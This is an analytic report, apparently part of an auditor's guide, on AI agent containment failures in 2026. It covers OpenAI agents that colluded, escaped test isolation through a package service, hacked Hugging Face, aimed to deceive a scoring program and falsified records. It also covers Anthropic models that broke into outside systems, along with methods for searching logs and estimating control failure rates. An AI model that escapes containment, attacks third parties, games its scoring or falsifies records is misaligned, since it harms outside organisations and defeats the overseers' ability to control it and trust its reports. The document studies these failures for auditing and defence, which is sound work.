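A replay that uses only the transcripts of misbehaving agents cannot show how often the monitor would raise false alarms. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents that week and the monitor raised false alarms on about one in 200 of them. The genuine page would have arrived among about 100 false ones, and tired staff might well have dismissed it.

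To check both claims, an independent tester would need:

- the exact version of the monitor, with a list of the examples its developers used to improve it
- complete records from the period, including those of agents that behaved well
- the time, severity and wording of the first alert
- records of other incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen
- for the hundredfold claim, the model, the two sets of instructions and the results of every run

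The tester would also need to know whether the records are accurate. METR found that agents had falsified the results of some commands in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs or different runs, but the tester can't trust a replay until someone establishes which record the monitor would have read.

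### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The company agreed to let them examine seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
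- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute?

METR's investigation explicitly excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned repairs. METR thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this. Its investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the controls had to handle, but much less about why they failed.

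The investigators' main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. OpenAI initially gave them only selected sets totalling about 285 transcripts. The investigators suspected that these were incomplete, so they drew messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

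OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. This time the investigators found the agents behind 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages, so they could be 95% confident that missing agents had written less than about 4.7% of the messages. The method would suit any audit in which a company selects the records, as long as the auditor can draw the sample from a list separate from those records.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Among 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined quickly. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried, so OpenAI could not have relied on the agents to report one another.

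The message board also made separate containers less useful as protection. Once one agent found a weakness, the others could learn of it within minutes, so one discovery could defeat the isolation of hundreds of agents. This is a common-cause failure, and a calculation that treated every container as an independent barrier would have badly underestimated the risk.

METR acknowledges that its investigators could not run the main research model. They also had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but says it might have missed them.

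Critics object that OpenAI chose the questions, could redact any non-public information and will decide whether to invite the investigators back. They also object to the investigation's 13 July cutoff, which excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That breach caused the alert on 19 July.

These objections are fair, but they matter more for the questions OpenAI excluded than for what METR reported. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data, and the last set led them to discover the falsified records, a finding that reflects poorly on the company. METR also says that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions other than those the report notes. But METR acknowledges that its judgements during drafting took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

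### Why the agents did it

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR called on AI companies to log such events systematically and to investigate the root causes of the worst ones. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

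METR wants investigators to establish what happened and how far the agents would have gone in other circumstances. They should then trace the behaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also conduct ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. At OpenAI, investigators could interview staff but could not run the main model, and the behaviour's origins in training were out of scope.

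Different causes call for different repairs. Four explanations are consistent with the evidence from OpenAI and METR, and several could be true at once. The last two columns are suggestions.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Repair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks were impossible | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board | Remove them, or let agents report that a task is impossible | Run only tasks that models have solved |
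| Training had rewarded probing | Forbidden probing became more common during one training run, and some of it earned a reward | Change what training rewards | Train a copy without those episodes |
| Agents expected a check on how they got their answers | 97 of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour showed interest in the scoring program | Tell agents how the scoring works | Repeat the test with a clear description of the scoring |
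| Training had taught agents to cooperate | Some agents ruined their own chances to help the others | Train agents to ignore unverified messages | Plant messages from an imaginary agent |

OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks most wanted to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. In METR's sample of 100 agents, this was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main one for about 30%. An AI classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully.

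If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main motive for the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not submit those answers because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

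The early July repair shows the risk of fixing a flaw without asking why agents had exploited it. Staff blocked the routes agents had used through the package service, but the next test still contained impossible tasks. Its agents had the same reasons to look for a way out, and they found one within two days.

A full root-cause investigation can take weeks or months, as METR accepts, and a company can't leave a dangerous run going while it waits for the results. Controls outside the model are useful because they don't depend on the motive. A container with no route to the internet holds an agent whether it is looking for solutions or trying to deceive a scoring program. It therefore makes sense to stop the run and strengthen the isolation first. The company should not count retraining as a repair until tests show that the behaviour has gone.

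### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the incident. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company in September. According to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His office also says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

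No court has tested these allegations. The OpenAI statements that the L.A. Times quotes predate the lawsuit and do not answer it directly. In them, OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and promises stronger controls, more isolated test environments and faster intervention. OpenAI comes closer to a defence in the technical report, where it attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says its controls balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood about the threat at the time.

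The flaw that agents used in July was previously unknown, and OpenAI had fixed the earlier one and reported it to the software's maker. But an internal team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and responders knew in June that agents were using the package service to reach other systems. Those observations were enough to show that agents were looking for a way out and had already found one, even if nobody could predict the particular flaw they would use in July.

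## Searching past logs for missed incidents

OpenAI worked out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Some victims never notice an attack, so an incident can stay unknown even though the developer's own logs contain every step of it. A look-back review is a search of stored logs for incidents that nobody noticed when they happened. It has five steps:

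1. Define the behaviour precisely enough for a reviewer to confirm or reject each case, for example "the agent sent a request to a system outside its test environment".
2. Collect every stored session in which the behaviour was possible. The list should come from a separate source, such as records of computing use.
3. Search all of them. With millions of sessions, this usually means a cheap filter followed by a language model that reads whatever the filter flags.
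4. Have people confirm the hits, and have a second person check some of those the first dismissed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments.
5. Estimate how many incidents the search missed.

The main advantage of searching logs over relying on incident reports is that the total number of sessions is known, so auditors can calculate an incident rate. Ten incidents found in a search of 100,000 sessions give a rate of 1 in 10,000, provided the search found them all. A search can also find near misses, which have no victim to report them.

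### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic began a look-back on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents within a day and disclosed them on 30 July. In each one, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation:

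- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, which reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

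According to the instructions for these tests, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, knew about it. In barrier analysis, the isolation would count as absent. Anthropic had also switched off its classifiers for these tests, and concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

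Detection was weak too. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to catch rare events. If it had reviewed a random 5% of runs (an invented figure), it would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six affected runs. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either, so waiting for complaints would not have worked.

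A quick review can find incidents and still misinterpret them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It was somewhat reassured that the research model stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised both judgements that September. The models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from points in its transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by luck the first time, and an auditor should not have coded that as a successful barrier.

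Anthropic also tested whether controls that were off during the incidents would have stopped them. The classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. These are replay tests, so they have the same limits as OpenAI's claims about its own monitor.

### The fourth incident

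The first search missed an incident from January 2026. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI-driven search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR. Because the search had failed to collect these sessions, a better method of reading transcripts would not have fixed the problem. An auditor should therefore ask how a company compiled its list of sessions before asking how it searched them.

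SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times but couldn't. It then entered an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and viewed one person's details. A monitor could easily have looked for repeated attempts to quit, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

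Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been less serious ones.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic says the agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the incident investigation.

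### From a search to a rate

Anthropic's figures can produce several rates, depending on what an auditor counts. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals.

| Count | Rate per 100,000 runs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents in the first search | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| 6 affected runs in the first search | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| All 4 incidents, divided by 141,006 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 7.3 |

The last row is wrong, even though it uses every known incident. It counts each incident as one run, but Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It also includes an incident that was not among the 141,006 runs. The correct denominator for all four incidents would include the transcripts that the first search missed, and Anthropic has not said how many there are.

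The first two rows also have problems. The four Opus 4.7 runs shared a test, a misconfiguration and a target, so they are far from independent and the interval for six runs is too narrow. Irregular built the tests behind all four incidents, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. It is therefore risky to apply the rate to tests from other suppliers.

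A poorly chosen denominator can make any developer look safe. The wide search found seven affected runs in 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 per 100 million. This rate of affected runs is nearly 3,000 times lower than in the first search, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from activities with little opportunity for such an attack.

These figures don't measure how often the isolation failed. Isolation fails whenever a run that should be sealed has an open connection, even if the agent never uses it. To calculate the failure rate, an auditor would need to know how many of the 141,006 runs had a live connection. A separate review by Anthropic came closer to measuring this. In recent tests that the company ran itself, it found several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a break-in to an outside system, so a review that counted only break-ins would have missed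 them.

### Estimating what a search missed

Reviewers can check for missed incidents by carefully reading a random sample of the sessions that the search did not flag, but this works only for common failures. Anthropic's first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and found nothing, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts contained incidents, which would still allow for about 470,000 missed incidents.

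Another way to check a search is to plant incidents in the logs and see whether it finds them, as testers do for monitors. Known incidents can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's wide search found all four incidents the company already knew about, but with only four trials, it could still miss up to 53% of similar incidents at 95% confidence. That bound is optimistic because Anthropic knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

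The third check compares two independent searches. Suppose the first finds n1 incidents, the second finds n2, and m incidents appear in both. The first search therefore found m of the second search's n2 incidents, so its catch rate is about m / n2. Dividing n1 by that rate gives an estimate of the total, N:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. They use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

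In an invented example, a search of transcripts finds 40 incidents and a search of network records finds 30, with 24 in both. The transcript search finds 24 of the 30 incidents in the network records, or 80%. If it also finds 80% of all incidents, the total is about 50 (40 / 0.8). The two searches together find 46 different incidents, so about 4 remain unfound.

The estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both tend to find the same conspicuous incidents, m will be too large and N too small. If another 30 incidents occurred on a test system that stored no logs, neither search could find them, and the estimate would still be 50 although the true total was 80. The method is also unstable when there are few incidents. If one search finds four and the other three, the estimate is 6 with two matches and 12 with one.

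Anthropic's two searches were not independent, since Anthropic designed the second after it knew of all four incidents. The estimate they would give, 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, therefore does not reliably show that no incidents are missing.

A good second search would use evidence other than transcripts. An AI that reads transcripts can accept a model's excuse that its environment is simulated, as one of Anthropic's new monitors did in the Mythos 5 incident. Network records show where the traffic went, whatever the model wrote. An auditor could search those records separately and compare the results of the two searches.

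A search that finds nothing needs the same care. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Such a result is more reassuring when the search covers more runs and catches a larger share of incidents. After a clean search of 10,000 independent runs, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.03% if the search catches every incident and about 0.06% if it catches half.

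### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's look-back covers much more material. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company is searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face attack remained the most severe incident OpenAI had identified.

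Outsiders found some of OpenAI's incidents too. On 4 September, researchers led by Nightingale published a report on about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

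OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report cases of misalignment to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company may publish a case before it has fixed the behaviour. It prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

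The first six reports described models that hid mistakes from users, one that used an exposed access key without permission, and one that put a file online so that it could cite the file. OpenAI said the six were not a complete account and should not be taken as evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

That warning applies to the framework as well as the first batch. The framework's priorities suit researchers who want to learn about new kinds of misbehaviour. These researchers learn little from the fiftieth repeat of a known failure, and it may go unpublished, but an auditor needs all fifty cases to calculate a failure rate. An auditor should ask for the internal list of flagged cases, including those the leaders decided not to pursue.

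### The count of at least 80

California's lawsuit contains a much larger number. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If so, the count comes from OpenAI, although the state made it public. The state also says this count is higher than the number OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found.

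It is less clear what the 80 incidents are. The attorney general's office also describes the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A loss of control may not be the same as a cyber incident. For example, an agent that uploads a file without permission has gone beyond its instructions but hasn't necessarily attacked anyone. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

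The incidents also differ greatly in size. The Hugging Face attack counts as one, although about 700 agents took part. One incident can affect many organisations, so the 80 incidents can't be compared with the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified. The incident count can't be converted into a rate without the number of test runs.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He neither confirmed nor denied the count in the statements quoted by KPBS and The Vanguard USA. The company says it has engaged constructively with the state, but according to the complaint, it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

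### From event to discovery to disclosure

Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta has said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* mentions a case involving Meta's Muse Spark model. The Indian Express reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, disclosed incidents months after they happened.

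The table compares the delays. Several discovery dates for OpenAI's cases come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Dates are in 2026 unless otherwise stated, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | About 7 months | Up to 39 days |
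| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Up to about 4 months | 6 days |
| UK AI Security Institute: attacks during its hacking tests | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | 3 days | 7 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | – | 4 September, by outsiders | – | – |
| OpenAI: file uploaded for a citation | October 2025 | 25 May | 16 September | About 7 months | 114 days |
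| OpenAI: agents sharing files online | April | – | 16 September | – | – |
| OpenAI: exposed access key | – | 25 May | 16 September | – | 114 days |
| OpenAI: instructions to hide mistakes | – | 9 July | 16 September | – | 69 days |
| OpenAI: unrelated instructions in summaries | – | 9 August | 16 September | – | 38 days |
| Meta: Muse Spark | – | – | Months after the event | – | – |

An auditor should track the time to discovery separately from the time to disclosure, because discovery depends on monitoring while disclosure depends largely on the company's decisions. Anthropic took months to discover its first three incidents but less than a week to disclose them. OpenAI took almost four months to disclose two of its cases after finding them.

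A long discovery delay is also a reason for a company to keep its logs longer. A developer that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have lost the record of the January incident well before August.

The table probably makes discovery look faster than it is, because it includes only incidents that somebody found. Delayed discovery also makes recent months look safer than earlier ones. Suppose a developer has ten incidents every quarter and finds half of them in the same quarter and the rest in the next. At the end of September, it would have found all ten incidents from each of the first two quarters but only five from the third. By the end of December, the third-quarter count would also have risen to ten.

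### When a rising count reflects a better search

Anthropic's count of real-world break-ins in these tests rose from zero to four between July and September 2026. All four had happened before the look-back began, so the increase came from searching and was not a sign that Anthropic's controls had recently got worse. Penalising a company for such an increase would discourage others from searching.

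An auditor can tell whether a rise in known incidents reflects more incidents or better searching by grouping incidents by the date they happened and dividing each period's count by the search's catch rate. Suppose a developer knows of 5 incidents from the first half of a year and 12 from the second. If its search caught 25% of incidents in the first half and 80% in the second, the true totals were about 20 and 15, so incidents fell by a quarter even though the known count more than doubled.

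Any company could attribute a rise in recorded incidents to better detection, so the auditor should run both the old and new versions of the search on both periods. If better detection explains the rise, the new search should find about 16 incidents in the first half, and the old one should find only about 4 in the second. If the old search finds 12 in the second half, incidents did increase, and the auditor would then have to find out whether the controls had weakened or the agents had put them under more pressure.

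## What public incident databases say about controls

An auditor who cannot search a developer's logs has to rely on public incident records. Some come from databases run by volunteers or intergovernmental bodies, and others from laws that require developers to report certain events. Most records describe the harm in some detail but contain little about the controls that should have prevented it.

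### Who reports, and what triggers an entry

| Source | Who reports | What triggers an entry | Information about controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a report, and editors select what to publish | An alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Whatever the submitted reports mention; sometimes a technical cause |
| OECD incidents monitor | Nobody; the OECD gathers news articles | News of an actual harm (an "incident") or a plausible future one (a "hazard") | No separate fields |
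| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of AI systems, to national regulators | A "serious incident", which requires actual harm | Answers about what went wrong and why |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the Office of Emergency Services | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | One of the four kinds involves subverted controls |

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Most of its top contributors come from civil society, as Wei and Heim note, so they seldom have inside knowledge of a company's controls. Editors can classify an entry under several schemes, including one for recording a technical cause as "known" or "potential". Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

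The cause of an incident is also different from a control failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The scheme attributes the remarks to "distributional bias", a problem with the training data. An auditor would also want to know whether the chatbot had an output filter and whether the filter was on. Logs could show this, but public databases don't contain them.

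Developers know much more about their controls than outsiders do, so mandatory reports could be more useful. Once Article 73 of the EU AI Act is in force, a provider will have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template with questions about when the incident began, when it ended and when somebody detected it. An auditor could use those dates to calculate how long detection took. The template also has questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, but a provider could answer both without mentioning a control that worked.

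### California's reporting threshold

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report one too, according to the bill text published by Sidley, a law firm. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
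- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts even without harm, but only under narrow conditions.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

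In the state's view, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet this threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that a state official told a hearing in August that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that three of the four categories did not apply and doubted that the fourth did. The public therefore learned how OpenAI's controls had failed from accounts that the law did not require.

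OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover what the agents did in July, but a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to report what they find.

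Even when a developer reports an incident, outsiders may learn little about it. California's Office of Emergency Services reports to the Legislature and the Governor, but the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, forbids the office to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, so they may face the same problem.

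### What an auditor can code from an OECD entry

The OECD's monitor covers the Hugging Face attack in an entry titled *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*. An AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD cautions that the monitor's contents are not its official views. According to the summary, OpenAI's models escaped containment during internal testing and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test, but they stole no customer data, and both companies have reinforced their safeguards. Other fields list the industry, the type of harm and the kind of task the AI was doing.

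| Control | What the entry supports | What fuller accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | It failed, but the code could be absent, degraded or defeated | Defeated: agents got round it through the package service |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Nothing | Absent: OpenAI had switched them off for the test |
| OpenAI's alert and stop | Nothing | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but let the run continue |
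| Hugging Face's own detection | Nothing | It worked, though only after agents had broken in |

An auditor could establish from the OECD entry that one control failed, but not how. The entry also omits a control that worked. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without OpenAI's help. An auditor who read only this entry could easily assume that nothing had stopped the agents.

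The harm classification is also doubtful. The AI counted the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, a category many people would reserve for things like power grids and hospitals. An auditor studying controls should use the entry mainly to find news coverage, then look for the companies' own reports.

### Extracting control performance from mining incidents

Mining analysts have a method for turning incident reports into estimates of control performance:

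1. Match the incident to a known type of unwanted event, such as a vehicle collision, and find the bow-tie for it. If the event is new, draw one.
2. Code each control on the bow-tie as effective, ineffective or absent, and note the reasons for any failure or absence.
3. Calculate the percentage of incidents in which each control was ineffective or absent.
4. For events that could have killed somebody, separate those that a control stopped from those in which only luck prevented a death.
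5. Ask local and subject experts to criticise the results before using them to select critical controls.

The reasons recorded in the second step help a company write better performance standards. The percentages are meant to measure how effective a control is, or its probability of failure on demand (PFD), but they need careful interpretation.

Suppose analysts code 50 reports of trucks that collided or nearly did. The proximity alarm worked in 10 cases and failed in 25, and in the other 15 the truck had no alarm. The alarm was therefore ineffective or absent in 80% of the reports, but the 15 cases without an alarm are failures of implementation. When trucks had an alarm, it failed in 25 of 35 cases, or 71%. If the alarm also prevented 1,000 collisions that nobody reported, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be 25 in 1,035, or about 2.4%, rather than 71%.

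### Labelling barriers with a language model

Coding reports by hand is slow, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority receives more than 30,000 reports of safety events a year. Ricketts (2025), in *Enhancing Bowtie Hazard Analysis*, trained a language model to do part of this work on reports about lithium batteries, which can catch fire on aircraft and already had a bow-tie.

The technique came from software that analyses product reviews. Ricketts labelled 1,300 reports, marking each barrier, the words that described how it performed, and whether it was effective, ineffective or unclear. At about 25 reports an hour, this would take about 52 hours. The model was a version of BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. Ricketts trained it on 1,000 of the reports, used another 150 during development and kept the last 150 for the final test.

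In that test, 66% of the model's answers were correct, but it found only 41% of what Ricketts had marked. If a set of reports described 100 barriers, the model would return about 62 answers, 41 right and 21 wrong, and miss the other 59 barriers.

Ricketts then ran the model on 1,000 reports and grouped the barriers it found into ten themes. X-ray screening did well because staff often reported batteries it had detected. The notice that tells a captain about dangerous cargo did badly because it often contained errors. Five safety professionals rated the results out of 5. They gave 4.6 for consistency and 4.2 for new insight into how well barriers worked, but only 3.4 each for accuracy and reducing their workload.

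The model had no label for an absent barrier. For example, it returned nothing for reports of phones crushed in aircraft seats. Ricketts recommends close attention to such cases because there may have been no barrier. But an empty result can also mean that the reporter didn't mention a barrier or that the model missed it, so a person has to read those reports.

Ricketts also found that safety professionals disagree about what counts as a barrier, and expected the model to need more training to handle other kinds of report. A newer model would probably read the reports more accurately, but it still couldn't recover information that the reporter left out.

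### Missing successes and missing failures

Suppose three controls appear in a database that contains every failure and no successes.

| | Control A | Control B | Control C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Demands it stops | 990 | 0 | 99,000 |
| True PFD | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Reports in the database | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that show a failure | 100% | 100% | 100% |

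Incident reports alone don't show how reliable a control is. Suppose control A works on 990 of the 1,000 occasions it is needed, control B on none of 1,000, and control C on 99,000 of 100,000. If a public database records every failure and no successes, all three controls fail in every report. Counting the reports doesn't identify the better controls either, because B and C have 1,000 each, although C is as reliable as A. An auditor also needs to know how many times each control was needed, and a public database doesn't include that total. A search of a developer's logs at least starts from a known number of sessions.

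A database that accepts only actual harm necessarily overrepresents barrier failures. Harm occurs only when every barrier that could have prevented it has failed, or has acted too late or too weakly. An analyst who codes those barriers will therefore find failures, however well the barriers usually work.

Reporting some successes helps, but less than one might expect. If the true PFD is p, and reporters record every failure but only a share s of the successes, then:

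apparent PFD = p / (p + s × (1 − p))

For control A, the apparent PFD is 17% if 5% of successes are reported and 2% if half are. An auditor who knew the share of successes reported, s, could correct the estimate exactly, but in a voluntary system nobody knows it.

The bias can also make a control look better than it is. Staff write a report when an X-ray finds a battery, but often nobody notices when it misses one. Suppose screening misses 30 of every 100 batteries and only 6 of those misses are discovered. The records would show 70 successes and 6 failures, an apparent PFD of 8% when the true figure is 30%. Estimates for AI monitors are open to the same error, since a company knows which actions its monitor flagged but not which ones it missed.

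### Four fields that would repair the records

| Field | What a developer would report | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | How often each control had to act during the period, including its successes | Calculate a PFD |
| Near misses | An account of each event that stopped short of serious harm | See which controls worked after others had failed |
| Control status | The version and settings of each relevant control, and whether it was absent, degraded, defeated or successful | Separate failures of implementation from failures of effectiveness |
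| Exposure | The number of agent runs, hours of operation or requests | Compare companies, or years, with different amounts of activity |

Near misses and control status belong in reports on individual events. Demands and exposure are totals, so a developer would report them at regular intervals, even if nothing had gone wrong. California already has a reporting process that could include these totals. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

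The totals would need strict definitions. Suppose a company's isolation fails on 10 of 1,000 real escape attempts. If the company also counts 99,000 routine software requests that the isolation blocked, the calculated PFD falls from 1% to 0.01%. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited vague rules on reporting safety defects. One manufacturer denied that a problem was safety-related and later recalled cars because of it. Even strict definitions would leave out demands that nobody detected, so an auditor would still need planted tests to estimate how many a monitor misses.

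### Fields proposed in 2025

Several proposals from 2025 would make incident reports more informative, mostly about harms and causes. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, which cover how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, and whether several AI systems interacted. It also has categories for causes, such as human error and intentional misuse. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes mandatory reports that include technical documentation, the severity of the harm and the people affected. Its proposal also covers near misses. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* takes the fields in existing databases and adds others for causes, severity and distinct types of harm.

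Ezell and colleagues concentrate on AI agents and ask for evidence that would reveal much more about controls:

- Activity logs contain the instructions an agent received, its written reasoning and its actions. They also include the outputs of classifiers and other guardrails.
- System documentation identifies the exact model version and settings, and lists recent changes to the model and the software around it.
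- Tool information covers what the agent could do with each tool, how it got access, and any errors.

The incident report would include redacted or non-sensitive parts of the logs, while developers would keep the complete logs for investigators. Classifier outputs could show whether a control acted, and the list of changes could show whether somebody had recently altered it. An investigator could then code the control's status with some confidence.

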